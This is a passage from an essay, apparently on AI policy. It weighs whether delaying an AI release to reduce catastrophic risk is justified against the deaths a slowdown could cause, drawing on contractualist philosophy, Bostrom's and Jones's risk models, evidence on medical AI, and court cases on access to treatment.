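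The problem affects safety claims too. A boy born in 2050 after an early release, who later dies in an AI disaster, probably owes his existence to that release. If humanity goes extinct, the people who would have lived later will never exist to complain. Hare argues in *Voices from another world* (2007) against the view that only effects on actual people matter morally. If he is right, there may be strong reasons to protect future generations. But anyone who defends a delay by citing the 10^23 lives that extinction would prevent relies mainly on the value of those lives, since it is doubtful that people who never exist hold claims.

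In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran accepts that future people have the same kind of claims as everyone else but argues that these claims are weak, because nobody can do much to improve the prospects of any one person in the far future. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* similarly concludes that contractualism generally favours helping very poor people alive today over protecting future people, even when protecting future people would do more expected good. These doubts matter less for a one-year delay, since most of the people it might kill in the next few decades are already alive.

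### A patient and a child

In a hypothetical example, a year's delay raises a gravely ill patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points, because she may miss a treatment, but removes a 1% risk that a catastrophe will kill everyone. A healthy child gets the same protection from catastrophe and loses almost nothing by waiting.

| | Risk added by missed treatment | Catastrophe risk removed | Net effect of delay |
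|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill patient | 5 points | 1 point | 4 points worse |
| Healthy child | 0.01 points | 1 point | 0.99 points better |

Someone who compares single complaints will side with the patient, who has about four times as much at stake as the child.

Judging ex post does not strengthen the child's complaint. Steuwer imagines a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million Californians and otherwise harms nobody. On average it kills one person, as the roulette wheel does, but even the worst-off Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying. Likewise, a catastrophe that kills everyone or no one leaves the child with a 1-point complaint on either view. The patients' complaints may grow stronger, because if 1,000 patients each run a separate 5-point risk, about 50 will die, and someone's death is practically certain. But if they all depend on the same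 undiscovered drug, they may live or die together, and each complaint stays at 5 points.

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. A philanthropist can pay to save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk to a country of 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives on average. Curran argues that anyone who objects to adding up small complaints should save the ten, because the research will almost certainly save nobody.

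Curran also gives the best objection to this way of thinking. In her example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city's ten million people, and a government can either protect the city or pay for one distant patient's treatment. Comparing individual complaints one at a time favours the patient, even though protecting the city would prevent 5,000 expected deaths, and hardly anyone would want a government to choose that way. Curran suggests that a government can justify a programme of disaster protection because, over many hazards, it can expect to save somebody. She doubts that this defence extends to work on catastrophic risks, since each project changes the odds so little. But it could apply to projects that each reduce the risk by 1 percentage point. A rule that removed a separate 1-point risk from each of seventy AI systems would be slightly more likely than not to prevent a catastrophe.

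### Adding the complaints up

Suppose that patients like this one make up 0.1% of a population of one million, and that everyone else is in the child's position. The delay causes a net 40 expected deaths among the 1,000 patients (1,000 × 0.04) and prevents about 9,890 among the other 999,000 people (999,000 × 0.0099). In total, the delay therefore prevents far more expected deaths than it causes. Patients would have to make up about a fifth of the population for the two numbers to be equal.

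The patient may object that adding up small complaints would let the football fans outweigh the man in the transmitter room. Some philosophers answer by adding up only complaints that are serious enough compared with the strongest one. Curran draws a test from the work of Alex Voorhoeve: a smaller complaint counts only if a person may refuse to suffer the smaller harm when suffering it would save someone else from the larger one. In her example, Harry is obliged to cross a road to save a choking child, despite a tiny risk that a car will kill him. She concludes that tiny risks do not count against near-certain death.

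But the risk in the patient-and-child example is 20,000 times the reduction Arthur's research would achieve. Few people would say a child must accept an extra 1-point risk of death to spare a stranger a 4-point one. The complaints of the child and the other healthy people therefore pass the test, so even this cautious kind of adding favours the delay. Frick would probably accept the result too, since he was willing to let Jones die when enough other miners' lives were at stake.

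Changing the assumptions can reverse either result.

- **The size of the catastrophe risk.** Before counting any gain in safety, the delay costs about 150 lives in the million, 50 among patients and 100 among everyone else. It must therefore remove at least 0.015 points of risk to save more people than it kills. The 1-in-80,000 risk in the earlier example is too small, since removing it would save only 12 or 13.
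- **Years of life.** If a cure would give the patient ten more years, her 4 points are worth about five months. The child's 0.99 points, with 75 years ahead, are worth about nine months, so the child now has the stronger single complaint. A patient with 40 years to gain would still come out ahead of the child.
- **Endangering and blocking help.** The table treats a lost chance of treatment and exposure to a catastrophe as equally bad. Someone who agrees with Foot might count the exposure three times as heavily. The patient's complaint would then fall to 2 points and the child's would rise to about 3.

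### Whom the risks reach

Participants in the AI debate who weigh deaths from delay equally against deaths from catastrophe are right at least that an unnamed patient counts for as much as an unnamed victim of an AI disaster. Anyone who dismisses the people a delay would kill as hypothetical must dismiss the people a release would kill for the same reason.

The offset is mistaken because it ignores how the two risks are spread. Extinction would kill every living person, including the patient, so the minister can truthfully tell her that the delay protects her too. But delay mainly harms the old and the sick, who, as Bostrom points out, have the most to gain from speed. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes a similar tension in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. A disaster short of extinction could narrow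 the difference. An epidemic, for example, might be especially deadly for people weakened by age or cancer treatment, and the patient would then gain more from the delay than the child would.

Because the patient has the strongest single complaint, the minister has a reason to reduce it where he safely can. He might let cancer researchers use the system under supervision during the year of study. If that halved her added risk from the delay, her net loss would fall from 4 points to 1.5.

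If she dies anyway, her family may ask for compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why a government would owe it, since only her chances beforehand matter on that view. Yet her family surely has a stronger claim than the family of a patient who faced the same delay and recovered. Her chances may settle whether the minister was right to order the delay, but what he owes afterwards depends on what happened to her.

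## How many lives a delay would cost

Most of the comparisons so far have used made-up figures for how many people a delay would kill. Bostrom, who likened superintelligence to risky surgery, instead calculates which launch date would give people alive now the most years of good life.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average living person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average, because life expectancy at a constant death rate is one divided by that rate.

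If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means when x is below about 97%. The general rule also allows for quality of life. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the quality of life. A launch raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below:

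1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If people would live 60 more years instead of 40, the limit falls to 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Demographers estimate that curing every cancer would add about three years to life expectancy in rich countries, which gives a limit of about 7% (1 − 40/43). On this calculation, someone who expects AI to cure cancer but not to stop ageing has no reason to accept a risk near 97%.

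### How long to wait

Few people propose never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. He assumes that safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year, while people keep dying at a rate of 1 in 40. By his formula, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to:

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Here r is the rate of safety progress, which is 0.105 if research cuts the risk by 10% a year. With his death rates, the formula gives a risk level of 19%. A system that starts with a 20% risk reaches that level in about eight months. The table gives the best waiting time for other starting risks.

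| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety work progresses very slowly, it is usually better to launch at once, because waiting barely reduces the risk. A short wait is better when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. Long waits make sense mainly when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace.

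In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, they cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50% and less than four months if it starts at 5%. If it starts at 1%, it is best not to pause at all. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should build the system quickly and then be ready to pause before using it widely.

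Bostrom's paper is a weak basis for opposing every restriction. The hypothetical one-year delay holds back a finished system so that outsiders can study it, which is the kind of pause that is most often beneficial in his models. A speed limit on development does much worse. But the hypothetical system is far short of superintelligence, so its dangers and benefits are both smaller than those he considers.

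He also models safety tests. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. Testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario and lengthens it from 3.9 to 5.1 in another.

### Too many deaths

Assuming a constant death rate of 1 in 40 overstates how many people would die during a delay. It gives the right average lifespan, but it also means that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die every year. According to Bostrom's own introduction, 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of humanity. The rates differ because most people die in old age and most living people are not yet old.

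If the formula uses the real rate and safety improves by 10% a year, launching at once is best only when the risk is below 6%, rather than 19%. The launch of a system that starts at 20% risk should be delayed by about eleven years, instead of the eight months in Bostrom's table. The true figure is nearer ten years, because today's population will die faster as it ages.

The formula also shows how far people's interests diverge. These limits again assume that safety improves by 10% a year.

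| Person | Yearly death rate | Best to launch at once if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Patient who expects to live a year | 1 | 90% |
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 0.025 | 19% |
| Average person at the real death rate | 0.0075 | 6% |
| Healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | 0.0007 | Almost zero |

The 20-year-old has no medical reason to hurry, since his risk of dying is already as low as it would be after a successful launch. If the patient considered only her own lifespan, it would be sensible for her to accept a 90% chance that everyone dies. That explains her impatience, but it is a poor reason to let her choose for him.

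Some people think a life of about seventy years is complete, so the old lose little if they die before advanced AI is launched. Bostrom acknowledges that this view would justify much longer waits, but he rejects it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

He acknowledges that his models are limited because they assume somebody can choose the launch date. A real pause might move the work into military or secret projects, or let computing power accumulate so that progress afterwards was more sudden and more dangerous. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer voluntarily gives up some of its lead, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium has no such automatic end, which is a good reason to give it an end date.

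### Money and years of life

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about wealth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that a journal published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He calculates how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year.

How much risk society should accept depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, doubling a person's income always adds the same amount of well-being, and society should accept a risk of up to about 35%. When gamma is 2, money can't raise well-being above a certain ceiling, and the limit drops to 4.9%. When gamma is 3, the limit is 1.9%. Even infinite wealth would raise the limit only to 7.1% when gamma is 2 and 2.6% when it is 3.

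If AI also improves medicine enough to halve the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the limits on acceptable risk rise from 4.9% to 29% and from 1.9% to 26.5%. They rise because a rich person benefits much more from extra years of life than from extra money. On these figures, economic growth alone justifies a risk of a few per cent at most, unless gamma is close to 1, and the case for accepting a higher risk depends on AI extending lives.

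These limits are for a country as rich as the United States. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones points out that an extra thousand dollars matters more to poor people, who might therefore accept more risk. He also warns that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

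Jones acknowledges that his basic comparison, between using AI and not using it, leaves out the important option of making it safer first. He also acknowledges that the comparison treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is worse. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds economic growth without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk because people would get richer anyway. Houlden later found an error in the code that calculates the best length for a pause. In the corrected version, a pause is better in some cases where it wasn't in the original.

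Money may also buy some of the safety that a delay is meant to provide. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even counting only people alive today. So if doubling the experts' budget would let them finish in six months, the Article 4 test would probably require the minister to provide the money before asking the patient to wait a year.

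### Bostrom's critics

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's conclusions reckless. He objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences, including the wish for humanity to continue. He thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

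Bostrom replied to similar criticisms in the online discussion of his paper. He does not endorse the focus on existing people as the whole truth, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth working out. He added that an analysis of the consequences can inform a decision, whoever ought to make it. This is a fair defence of the calculations, but it doesn't answer Häggström's point about who should decide.

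Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom states without qualification that surgery is the right comparison, but elsewhere says he is not advocating any particular policy. When a commenter made the same accusation, Bostrom conceded that people might well misuse the paper in this way.

Caring even slightly about future generations can make the wait before launch much longer. Another reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for those who come later. With a starting risk of 20% and safety improving by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years. These people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

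A harder objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can be read as the share of humanity that a launch would kill. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 more years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the launch would pass the simplest test, yet hardly anyone would allow it. Bostrom replied that the test was not meant to show what is acceptable, and that killing a random part of humanity may differ morally from letting technology advance. His reply is sensible, but in making it he concedes that a gain in average life expectancy does not make a launch permissible.

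### The break-even point for one year

Suppose AI would prevent every death, and a government delays it by a year. Then 62 million people would die whom AI would have saved. For the delay to save as many people on average, it would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, since 0.75% of 8.3 billion people is about 62 million. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.075 points, or about 1 in 1,300, would be enough.

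The reduction in extinction risk has to last. If the company releases the same dangerous system a year later, everyone gets an extra year, but extinction is no less likely than before.

Whether a year of work can lower the risk enough depends on how large the risk was to begin with. Suppose the work removes a tenth of it. If the risk starts at 50%, as Geoffrey Irving believes, a year's delay removes five points and easily saves lives overall. If the risk is 5%, the delay removes half a point, which still saves lives overall unless AI would prevent more than two-thirds of all deaths. If the risk is 1%, the delay removes 0.1 points, and it causes more deaths than it prevents if AI would prevent more than about 13% of deaths. People who agree about the value of a life can therefore disagree about the delay because they disagree about the size of the risk or the share of deaths AI would prevent.

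Counting years of life rather than lives usually favours the delay. Extinction would take 40 years from the average person, whereas a new drug might give an elderly patient ten. The break-even reduction in extinction risk then falls from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.19, even if AI would help everyone who was about to die. If AI stopped ageing, though, the old would lose as many future years as the young, and the break-even reduction would return to about 0.75 points.

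All these calculations add up lives without accounting for how the losses are spread. They also assume that AI would prevent a substantial share of deaths, an assumption that can be partly tested against medical evidence.

### What AI has done for patients

The best-known drug from an AI company is rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within five years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial that randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo. The amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on placebo.

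This is an encouraging result for a disease that usually only gets worse. But this was a phase 2a trial, an early test mainly of safety, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The trial was also much too small and short to show whether the drug helps anyone live longer.

Other early results are mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 such drugs that had completed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Of these, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which begins to test whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, which is about normal. In 2025 the company Recursion abandoned a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after early signs of benefit did not last. AI seems to be better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will work, though ten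 drugs are too few to be sure.

At least one drug has gone further. In December 2025, Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists found with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, had met its main goals in two phase 3 trials, the large studies that usually come before approval. Psoriasis is rarely fatal, so this result is better evidence that computers can help discover medicines than that they will soon save many lives.

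AI has also changed how researchers design proteins. *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins* (Vázquez Torres et al., 2025) describes small proteins, designed with AI, that bind to toxins from cobras and their relatives. Some of them protected mice from a lethal dose. The work took far less laboratory screening than older methods, but no one has yet shown that the proteins save people who have been bitten.

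The evidence on diagnosis is stronger because the trials are larger. The final results of MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial described earlier, appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Doctors found cancers between screenings in 1.55 of every 1,000 women whose scans were read with AI support, compared with 1.76 of every 1,000 whose scans were read the standard way. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the AI-supported method is no worse. The method also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial did not show whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths from breast cancer.

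*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reports a trial in Taiwan with 15,965 hospital patients. Their doctors were randomly assigned to work as usual or to receive AI warnings about dangerous results from electrocardiograms, a cheap and common heart test. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group and 4.3% in the other group had died, a difference of about one death prevented for every 140 patients.

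AI may also have helped to save lives in the pandemic. In February 2020 researchers at BenevolentAI, using software that searches medical knowledge, suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Britain's RECOVERY trial later gave it to about half of 8,156 hospital patients, and 12% of them died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. Doctors might have thought of baricitinib anyway, but the software helped researchers identify it very early.

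These benefits are real, and withholding a proven heart alert from hospitals would lead to deaths. But the benefits are still far from preventing a tenth of the world's deaths, which is more than six million a year.

### Trials and delivery

The baricitinib case was quick because the drug already existed. New drugs usually take much longer. The American industry group BIO found that between 2011 and 2020 about 8% of drugs that entered phase 1 won approval in the United States, and that the successful ones took ten and a half years on average. Even if an AI system designed a perfect molecule tomorrow, testing and approval would still take most of that time.

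If better molecules from AI raised the phase 1 success rate from BIO's 52% to the 88% in Jayatunga's count, and success rates in later phases stayed the same, about 13% of drugs would win approval. That is a large improvement, but most drugs would still fail, mainly in phase 2.

Dario Amodei argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. He is right that powerful drugs are easier to test, since a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days, and regulators could authorise it within a year because the vaccine worked so well and the disease was so common. But researchers testing whether a treatment prevents death from a slow cancer still have to wait for deaths to occur, however well the treatment works.

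Bostrom doesn't expect AI just short of superintelligence to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass trials and then reach people around the world. Yet in his main models, the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as superintelligence arrives. If treatments took another ten years after that, the patient in the invented case would almost certainly die with or without a delay.

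Even with a lag of this kind, if everything happens a year later, a year's worth of people still miss the treatment, although they are people who fall ill ten years from now. Fewer people miss it only if a one-year delay in AI delays the treatment by less than a year. This could happen if drugs were already waiting for trial patients and laboratory space, or if companies used the year to prepare for faster testing.

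New discoveries would also solve only part of the problem. *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk and colleagues, 2018) estimates that 8.6 million people a year in poorer countries die of conditions that health care could have treated. About five million of them received poor care, and the other 3.6 million received none. AI could help by guiding nurses or reading scans where there is no specialist, but many of these patients need a clinic, a trained nurse or a drug that has existed for decades, not a more powerful model.

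### General and specialised systems

The medical successes described above came mostly from specialised systems, which a government could leave in use while it held back the most capable general models.

But general models are becoming more useful to science. *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025) describes a team of general language models that planned a project to find small antibody-like proteins against new coronavirus variants. The models chose specialised tools, including AlphaFold, wrote the code to connect them and produced 92 designs. Two looked especially promising in laboratory tests. As Barnett argues, slowing general models could therefore delay some medical work even if every specialised tool were exempt.

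Larger hoped-for benefits seem to depend more on general systems. Bostrom's 1,400 years require something like stopping ageing, which no specialised tool is close to doing. So people who expect a delay to cause tens of millions of deaths are mostly counting on the same systems that worry the minister. They may be right about what those systems could do, but then they should also take seriously the harm the systems could cause if they went wrong.

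Medical progress from specialised AI would reduce the number of deaths during a delay to general AI. A reader criticised Bostrom for not estimating how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He replied that such advances would be a good way to lengthen the best delay, and that AI short of superintelligence might provide them. In one of his scenarios with a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if death rates fall to the level of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch. A government that slows general AI therefore has good reason to also fund medical AI.

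A particular slowdown may cause a much smaller share of deaths than AI might eventually prevent. Suppose, with made-up figures, that AI would eventually prevent 30% of deaths, that half of this benefit depends on the general systems that governments hold back, and that delaying those systems by a year delays treatments by six months. A one-year worldwide slowdown would then result in 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 62 million annual deaths, or about 4.7 million. To save that many lives, the slowdown would have to reduce the probability of extinction by about 1 in 1,800.

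The minister is delaying only one company's system, and scientists can still use competing systems. If the delay causes 1% of the loss from a worldwide slowdown, about 47,000 people will die who would otherwise have lived. That is a terrible loss, even though nobody will be able to name most of the dead. It is still less than half the 100,000 expected deaths in the earlier disaster example, so if the year of study removes a danger of that size, the delay will save more lives than it takes.

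## What happened when access claims met safety rules

As of December 2026, no court or treaty body is known to have ruled on whether an AI restriction violates the right to science. The closest precedents concern drugs, embryos and a crop. Only the embryo case was argued under Article 15, but in each one someone said that a safety or ethics rule was harming people's health or causing deaths.

### Drugs that had passed one test

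Abigail Burroughs, an American student, died of cancer in 2001 at 21 after failing to get experimental drugs that might have helped her. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on behalf of terminally ill patients who had run out of approved treatments. The Alliance wanted these patients to be able to buy drugs that had passed phase 1, an early safety test that usually involves only 20 to 80 people. It said all three phases took nearly seven years on average, far longer than its members could wait.

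The US Constitution forbids the government from depriving anyone of life or liberty without due process of law. American courts have read those words as protecting some fundamental liberties, which the government may restrict only for a compelling reason and through narrowly drawn rules. In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2006), a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held by two votes to one that the patients had such a liberty.

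Judge Judith Rogers, who wrote the opinion, relied partly on the old common-law right to save one's own life. She also cited a rule that anyone who intentionally stops a third person from giving necessary aid is liable for the harm that follows. Huemer blames Sam on roughly the same ground for keeping Marvin from the market. Rogers reasoned that because patients may refuse treatment that keeps them alive, they should also be free to risk a treatment that might save them. The panel sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the FDA's reasons were strong enough, so the ruling itself gave no one a drug.

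The lower court never did so, because all ten judges of the appeals court reheard the case. In the D.C. Circuit's *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), the Alliance lost by eight votes to two. Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented on the panel, wrote for the majority. He traced American drug regulation back to a Virginia law of 1736 and concluded that governments had regulated the dangers of medicines as they became able to detect them. The majority therefore found no deeply rooted tradition of access to unproven drugs in the United States.

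Griffith rejected the comparison with blocking a rescue because the common-law rule protects only *necessary* aid, and nobody could know that an untested drug was necessary. He cited a figure that only 5% of cancer drugs that enter trials win approval. Rogers, dissenting this time, thought he had confused necessary with sufficient. She wrote that, by his reasoning, a driver speeding towards a cliff does not need to brake, because nobody can know beforehand whether the car will stop. She added that some Alliance members had died after being refused drugs that the FDA later approved.

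Rogers was right that a dying patient with one remaining option needs that option, however poor it is. But Griffith's figure still matters to how much the government took from her, since a 5% chance of a working drug is much less than Marvin's near-certainty of bread. The cancer patient in the invented case is even further from a working drug, because the AI system she wants might only help somebody find a drug that would then face the same odds.

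Because the majority decided that the liberty was not fundamental, the FDA needed only a rational basis for its rule, and protecting patients from toxic drugs easily met that standard. A patient relying on the Covenant would start from a better position, because the Article 4 test requires the state to justify its restrictions. Griffith stressed that the Alliance could still take its case to Congress. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in January 2008.

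### The right to try

Congress eventually gave patients much of what the Alliance had asked for. Under the Right to Try Act of 2018, a patient with a life-threatening disease and no approved options left can take an experimental drug without the FDA's permission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, the drug must have completed phase 1, must not be approved for any use and must still be in active development. The Act also limits how the FDA may use these patients' outcomes when it reviews the drug, so companies have less reason to fear that one death will prevent approval.

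Few companies have used the Right to Try Act. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*, the official count, shows 21 drugs between May 2018 and the end of 2024. The FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) requires companies to tell the agency how many doses they supplied and how many patients they treated, but the agency does not have to publish the number of patients. The public figures don't show how many people received each drug or whether anyone lived longer. The Cato Institute supports access, but its *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can’t They Use It?* describes the record as falling far short of the promises made at the signing.

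The Act removes a prohibition but does not require any company to supply a drug. A company may have only enough doses for its trials, or may not want to pay for patients outside them. The FDA's permission had seldom been the obstacle. Under its older "expanded access" programme, the agency approved about 99% of requests, though that figure excludes patients whose requests never reached it because a company had refused to supply the drug.

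This evidence doesn't refute Flanigan's argument, which is about threats of punishment against patients and willing sellers, because a prohibition can be wrong even if lifting it helps few people. But the evidence does count against large estimates of how many deaths such a prohibition causes. The duty not to block the drug was easier to write into law than the duty to provide it, which the law assigned to no one.

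The AI delay differs in one respect, because the company in the invented case is eager to sell. The later steps would still depend on people with no duty to the patient. If the minister lifted the delay and the system suggested a promising molecule, a drug company would have to decide whether to make it and whether to give the patient any.

### The Bulgarian cancer patients

Nine people with terminal cancer in Bulgaria wanted to try MBVax Coley Fluid, an experimental product that a Canadian company offered free in return for data on how they fared. No country had authorised it for sale, although several had let doctors give it to dying patients. Bulgarian law allowed a medicine not authorised there only if another country had authorised it, so officials refused. One of the nine, Mr Petrov, received seven doses in Germany before he ran out of money for living expenses and clinic fees. He and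 three other patients died within months of complaining to the European Court of Human Rights.

The patients and the mother of one of them relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects life and private life but contains no right to science. In *Hristozov and Others v. Bulgaria* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the right to life, by five votes to two, and rejected a claim of inhuman treatment by the same margin. The court accepted that the refusal had caused mental suffering, but found that it had not directly added to the patients' physical suffering, which came from the disease. This reasoning is close to the minister's answer that cancer, not his delay, would kill the patient.

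The Court rejected the claim about private life, which includes a person's choice of medical treatment, by only four votes to three. Both sides had argued it as a case of interference. The Court thought it could equally be a complaint that Bulgaria had failed to provide suitable rules, and saw no need to choose, because either way it had to strike a fair balance between the individual and the community. In a dispute over slowing AI, the distinction between blocking help and failing to provide it may therefore matter less in court than in moral philosophy, whether a patient or a minister relies on it.

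The judges weighed the patients' interest in a last chance of survival against three public interests: protecting desperate people from treatments that might harm them, keeping the general ban on unauthorised medicines from being weakened, and making sure that patients continued to join clinical trials. They acknowledged a clear trend in Europe towards letting dying patients use unauthorised drugs. They also admitted that Bulgaria's rule "decisively" favoured avoiding risk over possible benefit. But because European countries differed on the details, the judges held that Bulgaria had wide discretion and had not exceeded it. They also held that the state did not have to weigh each patient's circumstances separately.

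Judge Vincent De Gaetano, joined by Judge Nebojša Vučinić, would have found a violation. He wrote that the applicants wanted no public money and were asking the state to "get out of the way". But he defended only the freedom to make choices that do not harm another person's life or health. Even the judge most sympathetic to the patients on this point would therefore have had to ask whether access to an AI system that could help start an epidemic would harm other people.

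Judge Zdravka Kalaydjieva dissented on different grounds. She saw no conflict between the patients and the public, and complained that officials had never examined the product or named a danger it posed. Her criticism would apply to an AI delay if the minister held the system back for a year to allow an outside study, but the study was never done. He would then be relying on a risk he had not tried to measure.

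### The embryos in the freezer

The only precedent under Article 15 is a case brought by an Italian couple, S.C. and G.P. S.C. has a hereditary disorder that causes painful bone deformities. After fertility treatment produced ten embryos in 2009, tests found only one without the disorder, and it had a poor chance of implanting. She did not want it transferred. The clinic told her that Italian law did not let her withdraw her consent and threatened to sue, so she gave in, and later miscarried. The couple then asked for the nine remaining embryos so they could donate them to research. The clinic refused because Italy's Law 40 of 2004 bans research on embryos.

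They complained to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights under the Covenant's Optional Protocol, a separate treaty that lets individuals bring complaints against states that have accepted it. They argued that Italy's ban on this research was slowing the search for cures, including one for S.C.'s disorder, and that without a cure they had little chance of having a healthy child. The argument against slowing AI is very nearly the same.

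In its 2019 decision, published as *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol*, the Committee upheld part of their complaint, finding that pressuring S.C. into the transfer was a forced medical intervention and violated her right to health. But it declared the complaint about research inadmissible, so it never decided whether the ban was compatible with Article 15.

The couple had offered three arguments, and each failed for its own reason.

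- **The lost cure.** The Committee would have considered this claim if they had shown a "probable, or at least a reasonable, link" between donating these embryos and a treatment that would benefit them. Their evidence was about the promise of embryo research in general. It was not even clear that scientists would use these embryos to study this disorder, so the benefit was speculative.
- **Taking part in science.** They had not shown that giving embryos to researchers counts as participating in research. The Committee left open whether the Covenant contained such a right at all. It said that it did a year later, in its general comment.
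- **Freedom of research.** Neither of them planned to do any research, so the ban had not restricted their own freedom.

All three complaints failed under the rule that only actual or potential victims may complain. The Committee cannot review a law in the abstract just because someone thinks it is bad for science.

The first argument is the one that matters for the cancer patient. She would have to show that holding back this particular system in this particular year affected a treatment for her own cancer. A statement from the company that AI will cure most diseases would be as general as the Italian couple's evidence about stem cells. She might succeed if researchers testified that they had a drug programme ready, that it needed this system, and that she could join the resulting trial. The standard can be met, since it requires only a reasonable link. But it excludes most of the statistical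 lives that opponents of a slowdown count, because people who do not yet know they will fall ill can hardly show how a delay affects them personally.

A scientist whom the delay kept from her own experiments could show much more easily that she was a victim. A researcher who wants to use an AI system may therefore be best placed to bring an Article 15 challenge to restrictions on it, even if patients have more at stake.

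She would also need to live in a country that has accepted the complaints procedure. France, Germany and Italy have, but China and Britain have not, although both are parties to the Covenant.

### The rice that arrived late

These cases depended on what particular people could claim. The usual example of an attempt to count everyone harmed by a delay concerns Golden Rice, which European scientists genetically modified to make beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and children who get too little of it may go blind or die of infections they would otherwise survive. The scientists published their first version in 2000, but more than a decade later no country was growing it commercially.

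In a 2014 paper, "The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition", the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life years over the previous decade because of the delay. This is a total of years, not people, and it includes years lost to blindness and illness as well as to early death. If a child's death counts as 60 lost years, about 23,000 deaths would account for the total. If each later year counts for 3% less than the one before, as health economists often assume, it would take about 50,000 deaths.

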